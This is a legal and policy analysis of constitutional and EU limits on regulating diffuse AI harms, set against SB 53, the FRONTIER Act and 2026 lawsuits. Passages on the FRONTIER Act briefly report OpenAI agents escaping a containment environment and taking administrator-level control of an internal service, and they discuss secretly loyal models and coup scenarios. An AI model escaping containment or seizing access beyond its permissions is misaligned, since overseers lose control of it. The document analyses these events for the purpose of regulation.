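The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier violent convictions. The law counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent, along with any other crime that presented a serious potential risk of injury. The Supreme Court struck down this catch-all because judges could not tell how much risk a crime had to present to qualify.

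SB 1047's catch-all for comparably severe harms had a similar structure but might have survived a challenge. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court applied a looser test to business regulation because companies can study the rules and ask regulators to clarify them. The test is looser still when the penalties are civil.

A ban on "eroding human control over institutions" would be hard to defend even under the looser test, since no company could tell which of its sales broke the law. The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which California deleted from SB 53, would be much easier to defend. Federal racketeering law has relied on a "pattern" of crimes since 1970, and appeals courts have repeatedly rejected claims that the word is too vague.

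A company can challenge even technical terms as vague. xAI challenged "dataset" and "data point" as vague in a California law on AI training data, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from some demands to speak, so it matters most for laws that rely on disclosure, as the state acts do. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply:

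- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws pass.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

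In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since been similarly cautious about other subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories of content. The judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing moderation policies, but not its views on politically charged topics.

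The same court also blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to report on how their products might expose children to harm. The court applied strict scrutiny because the rule made businesses form opinions about harmful content, even though the reports would have stayed confidential. Sending a report only to Cal OES, as large frontier developers do with their internal-use summaries, therefore does not remove the First Amendment problem.

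xAI's case is the first major test for an AI disclosure law. The California act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and approximate size. Bernal decided that this was probably commercial speech, because the information could help customers compare models. But he thought *Central Hudson* "would appear to be more on-point" than *Zauderer*, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that he saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI winning later. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

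On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a closer parallel, a challenge to two California climate laws. One requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with over $500 million, the same figure that makes a frontier developer "large", to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the results:

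| What companies must disclose | Ninth Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|
| Emissions from sources they own or control | California can enforce the duty |
| Emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling they buy | California can enforce the duty |
| Other indirect emissions, from suppliers and customers | Probably violates the First Amendment |
| Climate-related financial risks | Probably violates the First Amendment |

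The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so it does not finally decide whether the laws are valid. California could immediately enforce the duties the court left in place, and the first reports were due the next day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

The ruling suggests that a law on diffuse AI harm could be open to challenge even if it only requires developers to disclose facts. A developer's count of requests to its own servers is like a company's figure for its direct emissions. An estimate of how many decisions its customers have delegated to AI is more like the figure for indirect emissions, because it concerns what other organisations do. A forecast of how AI will affect democracy is like the climate-risk reports, and requiring one is probably harder to defend because the subject is more political.

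The ruling may also help a developer challenge SB 53, which requires transparency reports that include summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. California could answer that a customer choosing a model needs to know whether it might help build a weapon, and that the developer is describing its own product. Those are good arguments, but they would be weaker if the Legislature expanded the definition of catastrophic risk to cover gradual social change.

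The First Amendment leaves more room for rules on how a product works. In August 2026, Judge Davila refused to stop California from enforcing limits on personalised social media feeds for minors against TikTok, Meta and YouTube (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). California adopted the limits because of evidence of harms, such as poor sleep and depression, that accumulate over months of use. The platforms argued that the limits burdened free speech, so a similar rule for AI companions would probably face the same challenge.

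### Interstate commerce and the December 2025 executive order

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. California imports almost all its pork, so the costs fell mostly on farmers in other states. The ban was still valid because it treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike.

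A state can therefore regulate models offered within its borders even if developers elsewhere have to change their practices, but it could not cap the number of decisions that AI makes nationwide. This makes it hard for a state to prevent harms that arise in national markets, such as a shortage caused by the three developers' food-buying agents. California could set an order limit for in-state wholesale trades, but the agents could still create a shortage through trades in Nevada.

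President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly by arguing that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also directed officials to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with AI laws they considered onerous. The order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court, and *Ross* makes the commerce argument difficult against a law that treats all developers equally. The threat of litigation and lost funding may still discourage state legislators. Congress could also preempt the state laws by statute.

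### The EU's internal-market power and legal certainty

The EU needs a legal basis in its treaties for every law. The AI Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules to make its internal market work properly. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. It held that Article 114's predecessor did not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A law based on that article had to genuinely improve trade between member states or remove appreciable distortions of competition, and banning tobacco advertising on posters and on ashtrays in cafés did neither.

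Laws on AI models can meet this requirement because companies sell the models across borders, and 27 different sets of national rules would obstruct that trade. Once a law meets it, the EU can also use that law to protect health, safety and consumers. But Article 114(2) excludes taxes and the rights and interests of employed persons. To tax AI to replace lost wages, or to give displaced workers new rights, the EU would need other treaty articles, and tax measures generally require every member state to agree. The EU's easiest route to legislation therefore covers only part of the harm from gradual delegation.

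The EU's principle of legal certainty resembles the American rule against vagueness. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981), the Court of Justice held that rules imposing charges must be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations. But the Court accepts broad terms in competition law, even where fines are large, if a company with good legal advice can foresee how the authorities will apply them. The term "systemic risk" is probably clear enough for a duty to assess risks and discuss them with the AI Office. A fine for failing to foresee slow social change would be harder to justify, unless the Commission had first told companies what it expected.

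### Laws that already regulate totals

Some existing laws deal with harm that no one participant causes alone, so the claim that legislators cannot regulate diffuse harm is too strong.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six common pollutants in the air, in addition to regulating individual polluters. In 2015 it set the ozone limit at 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. Each state decides how to divide the necessary reductions among cars, factories and other sources. In areas that exceed a limit, a large new factory generally has to secure reductions elsewhere before it can open. None of this requires proof that a particular source caused a particular child's asthma. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's power to set these limits in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

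Financial law can place a company under extra supervision because its failure would harm others, even if it has broken no rule. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created a council of regulators that can put an insurer or other non-bank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. The council considers the firm's size and connections with other firms. But a federal judge overturned its designation of the insurer MetLife in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fail or what supervision would cost it. By 2018, no non-bank firm remained designated on these grounds.

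The EU's Digital Services Act covers less measurable harms. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including effects on elections, civic discourse, fundamental rights, public health and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures to reduce the risks they find. Large platforms must therefore assess their effects on democracy, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves that topic largely to AI developers' judgment. The same duty might well fail a legal challenge in California after *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

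It is not yet settled how strictly regulators can judge these assessments under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned deceptive design, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not Articles 34 or 35.

Courts have also adapted liability law. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff said she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify the one that made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay the same percentage of the damages as its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

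These laws all depended on information that is mostly missing for AI.

| Existing approach | What it depended on | What is missing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on total air pollution | Monitors, and studies linking concentrations to illness | No unit for lost influence; no measure of AI's share of fraud |
| Supervision of systemically important firms | Accounts and records that regulators could demand | No authority collects figures on which industries depend on which model |
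| Systemic-risk duties for platforms | User counts, yearly audits and researchers' access to data | The AI Office has some comparable powers; the three states have few |
| Market-share liability | Identical products and known market shares | Models differ, and their shares of a particular use are private |

Market-share liability is the least useful of these approaches. DES pills shared a formula, so every manufacturer had created the same kind of risk, while AI models have different safeguards and make different mistakes. Courts could also usually identify the developers more easily than they could decide how much each contributed, as in the food-buying example. The *Sindell* rule might help scam victims who cannot tell which model the criminal used, but it would be unfair to a developer whose model would have refused to help.

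The lack of data is a reason to collect it, and lawmakers can legislate to do so. Congress began funding research on air pollution in 1955 and required national air standards only in 1970. An AI law could similarly start with measurement if it respected the limits on compelled speech.

### The November 2026 suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful or unfair business practice and has no casualty threshold or single-incident rule. The case tests whether an old, general law applies to AI risks that the frontier laws leave out.

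Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites many small incidents alongside AI companies' own warnings. The incidents include an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's chief executive on a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they seek one order to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint, and another to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research on more capable ones.

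Standing will probably be disputed early. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. According to EconoTimes, Irreplaceable Education Fund says it shifted resources from other work to address AI risks, which may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the time was not spent preparing for the lawsuit. The plaintiffs are in a better position in state court than they would be in federal court.

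The remedy, an order freezing five companies' products, may be harder to obtain. California judges can decline to issue an order that would require them to decide complex economic policy, as this one would. The developers could also argue that the Legislature chose disclosure over a ban when it passed SB 53. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 adds to other legal duties and does not replace them.

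The plaintiffs also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court used this doctrine to make three companies pay for inspecting homes and removing lead paint. The local governments had to prove that those companies had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing of the danger, but not whose paint was in which house. That reasoning helps the plaintiffs in the new suit with causation. However, the lead paint had already created a hazard in identifiable homes, and the new suit mostly concerns harm that has not happened yet.

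Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the case as of 13 November. It lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: AI improving itself, the development of superintelligence, catastrophic risk, hacking and escape from control. None describes a chief executive's coup, gradual delegation or interaction between companies' agents. The Unfair Competition Law did not prevent the plaintiffs from including these subjects, so their list suggests that dramatic dangers attract more attention even when people are free to choose what to challenge.

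Florida has used a comparable law against more scattered harms. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, addicted children and caused users to lose critical thinking skills. In September the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models and will not resume until it has added safeguards. The court had not decided the motion by mid-November, so the pause came before any ruling on the law.

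### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It began investigating AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each subpoena is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

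Federal consumer law suits small harms that add up. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit confirmed that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. Neovi ran a website for creating checks but did not properly verify that users controlled the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used the site over several years, and the court held Neovi responsible even though it had not committed the frauds itself. The 300 AI frauds look much more like *Neovi* than like a single incident under SB 53.

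The FTC can also demand documents without first filing a lawsuit, which a private plaintiff generally cannot do. It could ask a developer for every construction site's complaints about a crane-control model and find the pattern that thirty separate agencies had missed. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

But the FTC protects consumers, and someone who loses influence over the government has not obviously suffered a consumer injury. The agency usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first unfair practice, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds for victims. Its choice of targets also depends on its leaders. Curi notes that Anthropic had told investors it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. An FTC spokesperson said that people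 at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but Anthropic was the only company the agency named. A general law can reach more kinds of harm, but it also gives officials more room to favour or punish particular companies.

### Whether common law adapts better than statute

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that courts applying old, general rules handle new technology better than legislatures do. He describes a cycle, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people admire a technology, fear it and then regulate it too early. Legislators do not know how the technology will develop, and large companies influence the rules they write, which then become hard to update. General principles of contract, fraud and liability for injury keep working because they do not depend on one technology. Dickinson accepts some new legislation but thinks changes should be "rare,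 modest, and general".

SB 53 provides some support for this view. Its drafters tried to predict which disasters would matter, and their list leaves out accidents like the one with the factory ovens. Negligence law is not limited to a list of harms, and courts developed the *Sindell* rule and the *ConAgra* remedy for harms that no legislature had anticipated.

The argument is weaker when nobody has an injury to sue over, or when victims cannot see that their injuries are connected. Courts act on the cases people bring, usually after the damage is done. The California court decided *Sindell* nine years after federal regulators acted against the use of DES in pregnancy. A similar delay would matter more with a secretly loyal model, because a successful coup could leave nobody able to enforce the judgment.

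General law can also hinder a collective solution. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow AI development, which the users call an illegal restraint of competition. Even if the suit is weak, fear of it may make companies hesitate to limit a shared risk together. A court can only decide whether their agreement was lawful, while a statute could require joint testing or let companies coordinate under supervision.

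### Which obstacles would stop a law

These doctrines rule out a few possible laws and leave others open. No court has considered these exact rules, so these conclusions are predictions.

| Possible law | Main obstacle | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal ban on "eroding human control over institutions" | Vagueness | Invalid |
| A right for any citizen to sue in federal court over society's dependence on AI | Standing | Courts would dismiss suits by people with no concrete injury |
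| A state limit on total AI use nationwide | Interstate commerce | Invalid |
| A state duty on developers to publish their opinion of AI's effect on democracy | Compelled speech | Invalid |
| A state duty on developers to publish their number of business customers in each industry | Compelled speech, under a weaker test | Valid if the state shows why it needs the figures |
| A state duty to report linked thefts or deaths together | Vagueness, if "linked" is undefined | Valid with a clear definition |
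| A yearly test of whether state agencies can work without AI | None of these | Valid |
| An EU tax on AI to replace lost wages | Article 114(2) | Needs another treaty basis and unanimous agreement |

The test for state agencies is the easiest because a state can generally tell its own agencies what to measure and publish without raising compelled speech or interstate commerce issues.

California could add an aggregation rule to its incident reports to cover the 300 frauds and the crane accidents. This would carry little constitutional risk, because developers would mostly be reporting events that had already happened. Adding the same harms to the definition of catastrophic risk would be riskier, because large developers would then have to publish forecasts about them. The Legislature could limit that risk by changing only the definition used for incident reports.

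## Proposals to widen the laws and the case for keeping them narrow

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the most detailed federal proposal, would set a national definition of catastrophic risk much like California's. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Unlike the three state acts, the bill would let an official stop a model, but it would tie that power to the same short list of disasters.

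The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the draft in June. It also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its two main sections on frontier developers would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), whereas the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

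The House referred the bill to two committees, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face breach, new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

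### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

As introduced, the bill keeps California's harm thresholds, its single-incident requirement, its exclusions and most of its conduct list. The main change is to the item on weapons, which now includes cyber weapons and requires that the model's help be "not publicly available" instead of expert-level.

The FRONTIER Act would fill one gap in the state laws. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to build a program that destroys $2 billion of data, and they approve each of the model's steps. SB 53's conduct list probably doesn't cover the attack, because people supervised the model. The FRONTIER Act would cover it, because the Act counts a model's help in developing a cyber weapon even when people direct the model. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", so a developer could argue that ordinary hacking software does not qualify.

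The reporting duty changes more. Under the state acts, developers must report theft of weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would drop that condition and give developers 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any case where someone accesses, modifies or removes its weights without authorisation.

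The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* leaves out the word "modification", which matters for secret loyalties. If an engineer secretly trained a loyalty into a model, the company would have to report the change once it reasonably believed this had happened. Whether it would have to report a change ordered by the chief executive would still depend on who had authority to approve it.

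OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because its agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have disputed whether the unauthorised message board in May counted. It would have found it harder to leave out the 5 July event, when agents took administrator-level control of an internal service.

### Audits, verification and emergency orders

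The bill would place heavier duties on large developers, defined as companies that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore qualify even if it fell below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

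Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body. It would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, including for internal use, and report at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a bloodless coup, so an assessor who found a model well suited to one would not have to count that against it.

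If a verification organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

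An order could apply to particular people, so in principle the Secretary could bar one chief executive from using a model while others kept using it. But the risk would have to meet every part of the definition, so the risk of a bloodless takeover could not justify an order.

### What states could still do

The bill would displace state law on incident reporting, outside audits and verification, and developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. The bill forbids states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. A court might well reject that reading because it would defeat the sponsors' stated aim.

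The clause's wording on disclosure and audits refers to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines narrowly, so a state could argue that it may still make developers assess the risk of a bloodless coup. The wording on incident reporting is broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no casualty threshold and no limit to frontier models. California therefore probably could not make developers report the crane accidents as a group, and the federal law would not require it either.

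States could still regulate deployers, protect minors, enforce general laws and set rules for their own agencies. The clause does not mention prohibitions, so read literally, it would also let a state ban secret loyalties. A developer would probably argue that Congress meant to keep states out of model development altogether.

| Scenario | What the FRONTIER Act would add | What states could still do |
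|---|---|---|
| A company leader's bloodless coup | Reports of unauthorised changes to weights | Arguably, require assessments of coup risk or ban secret loyalties |
| Government misuse | Nothing for lawful federal activity | Limit their own agencies |
| Gradual delegation | Nothing | Test whether agencies can work without AI |
| Food-buying agents | Nothing | Cap what deployers' agents can order |
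| Factory ovens | Nothing | Require factories to have backup controls |
| 300 frauds over six months | Nothing, unless a court counts one incident | Apply fraud and consumer law |
| Crane accidents | Nothing | Make construction companies report which model they used |

### How the definitions can change

Gaps in California's definition of catastrophic risk matter more because officials cannot easily correct them. Only the Legislature can change the definition. The Department of Technology could comment on it, but the department's yearly review does not have to cover it.

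Under the FRONTIER Act, too, only the legislature could change the definition of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could update the requirements for frameworks but could not add a new kind of disaster to the definition. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but these usually let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

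The EU's arrangement is more flexible. The Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's computing threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The list of specified systemic risks is in the Code, not the Act, and Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes. A revised Code could therefore make concentration of power a specified systemic risk without new legislation. But the Code is voluntary, so a company that disliked the revision could decline to sign it. Any added risk would also have to meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the requirement that it be specific to high-impact capabilities.

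### Amendment 1: remove "single incident"

A legislature could replace "arising from a single incident" with "arising from one or more incidents". SB 53 would then cover the 300 frauds, because the model stole $3 billion without supervision. It would still not cover the crane accidents, the factory ovens or price collusion, because its conduct list excludes them.

The amendment would also classify ordinary misuse of a popular model as a catastrophic risk. At the average loss reported to the FBI in 2024, about 52,000 online frauds would add up to $1 billion. A widely used model might carry out that many for unrelated criminals over several years.

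A tighter version would add incidents together only if they shared either one plan or one fault in the model, and happened within 12 months. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could look for similar requests across accounts, but it would rarely know how much the victims had lost. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer could not see their requests.

### Amendment 2: add unlawful seizure of power

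A legislature could add "helping a person or group to seize or keep control of a government by unlawful means" to the conduct list. The drone attack in which an executive approves every target would then count, because the new item would apply even with human supervision. A bloodless coup would still fall below the harm thresholds, so the legislature would have to waive them for this item. The amendment could also cover a head of government who acts unlawfully, but not a leader who gains power entirely through legal steps.

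The word "unlawful" also creates problems. Dissidents who organise against a dictatorship usually break its laws, so a model that helped them might fall under the wording. Historians and novelists also ask models about coups. A legislature could protect most of these people by limiting the item to governments in the United States and to practical help with named crimes, such as rebellion. That would reduce coverage, since a takeover without force may not fit those crimes.

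A developer could test whether its model refuses to help outsiders plan a coup. To guard against its own leaders, it would need to keep records of internal use that they could not delete, and require several people to approve changes to the model. Someone outside the company would have to check these controls. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would have access to the necessary records and staff, so this amendment would probably work better in the federal bill than in SB 53.

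### Amendment 3: require a public body to assess combined effects

A legislature could instead require a public body to assess, every year, the risks that arise when several developers' models interact or when many organisations depend on one model. The body could demand usage figures from developers and access to their models. In the food example, it could test the three developers' models together and warn the supermarkets. It could also find out how many factories depended on the model that controlled their ovens. It would also need information from public agencies to study gradual delegation.

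This amendment would restrict little harmless activity, because an assessment penalises no one. The main risk would be to confidentiality. A government that knew which organisations relied on which model could put pressure on its critics' suppliers, so the law would need to strictly limit who could see the data.

Most large developers could supply usage figures for models they run themselves, but the body would have to survey deployers about downloaded models. It might also struggle to test combinations of models, which requires specialists and a lot of computing. Neither the verification assessments nor the Under Secretary's yearly report under the FRONTIER Act would do this work, because each assessment covers one developer and the report covers only reported incidents.

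| Scenario | Remove "single incident" | Add unlawful seizure of power | Assess combined effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodless coup | No change | Covered only if the harm thresholds do not apply | No change |
| Drone attack with a human approving each target | No change | Covered | No change |
| Gradual delegation | No change | No change | Measured, with agencies' help |
| Food-buying agents | No change | No change | Tested |
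| Factory ovens | No change | No change | Dependence measured |
| 300 frauds | Covered | No change | Possibly noticed |
| Crane accidents | No change | No change | Possibly noticed |

### A ban based on capabilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

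A rule that limits capabilities does not need a list of harms, a casualty threshold or a theory of who will misuse a model. If nobody may build AI that outperforms top experts, a chief executive cannot use it to replace a country's officials, whether or not the plan involves violence. But such a ban would do little about harm from ordinary models. An ordinary model can mistake Fahrenheit for Celsius, and simple algorithms were enough to cause the flash crash. The benefits agency could also come to depend on a model no more capable than today's.

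The ban's drafters have to define dangerous capabilities instead of dangerous outcomes, which may be just as hard. According to the Reason article, the bill would reach AI that people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Developers already use AI in their research, so that law would have to distinguish AI assistance from self-improvement.

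### The case for narrow laws

A court can count 51 injured people or add up $1 billion in damage, but it has no agreed way to measure lost influence over a government. Developers can also plan for a threat they can describe. If a law required them to prevent every serious social harm, they might write long documents about all of these harms without reducing any. But this argument supports the harm thresholds better than the conduct list, because the list excludes the deaths in the crane accidents and the damage to the factories, which are easy to count.

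Narrow definitions also limit what officials can do with strong powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, could shut down a model for up to 45 days before a court could review anything except constitutional claims. If the definition included harm to democracy, an administration could suspend a model it accused of favouring the opposition. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. People who worry about a government seizing power therefore have good reason to keep the grounds for a shutdown short and specific.

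Regulators have limited time and staff as well. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write three sets of rules. The office would also have to license verification organisations in a market so new that the bill requires a yearly report on whether there are enough of them. If the same office had to monitor jobs, elections and mental health, its staff could miss a report of stolen model weights among thousands of less urgent ones.

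Finally, a narrow bill is more likely to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the narrower SB 53. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, presents its focus on a handful of companies as a strength in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A narrow law would protect people from some disasters now, and legislators could widen it later.

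### Why critics consider SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard

States have less room to widen their laws later once federal law displaces state law. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, argued that the Great American AI Act would turn minimum standards set by the states into a federal maximum. At present, a state can amend a law it finds too narrow, and another state can go further, as Illinois did with audits. The FRONTIER Act would remove both options on the subjects it covers, without the three-year limit in the draft Great American AI Act.

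A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress drew similar criticism in October. It would let the government block only models that pose an imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also displace some state laws.

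In that draft, the narrow definition restricts the government more than the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" but later said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this restriction, since its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

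Critics can also argue that a wider bill now has a better chance of passing. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). On 19 November, a bipartisan group of three representatives published an outline of AI safety legislation that they call sweeping (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But President Trump could veto such a bill. Lau and colleagues note that he dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, then joined AI executives in a voluntary accord later that month.

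The case for narrow laws is strongest for shutdown orders and penalties, and the critics' case is strongest for gathering information, so a federal law could use a short list of disasters for emergency orders and a wider one for incident reports and public assessments. The FRONTIER Act does a little of this by requiring reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. It could go further by requiring developers to report linked deaths and thefts together, or by letting states require those reports.
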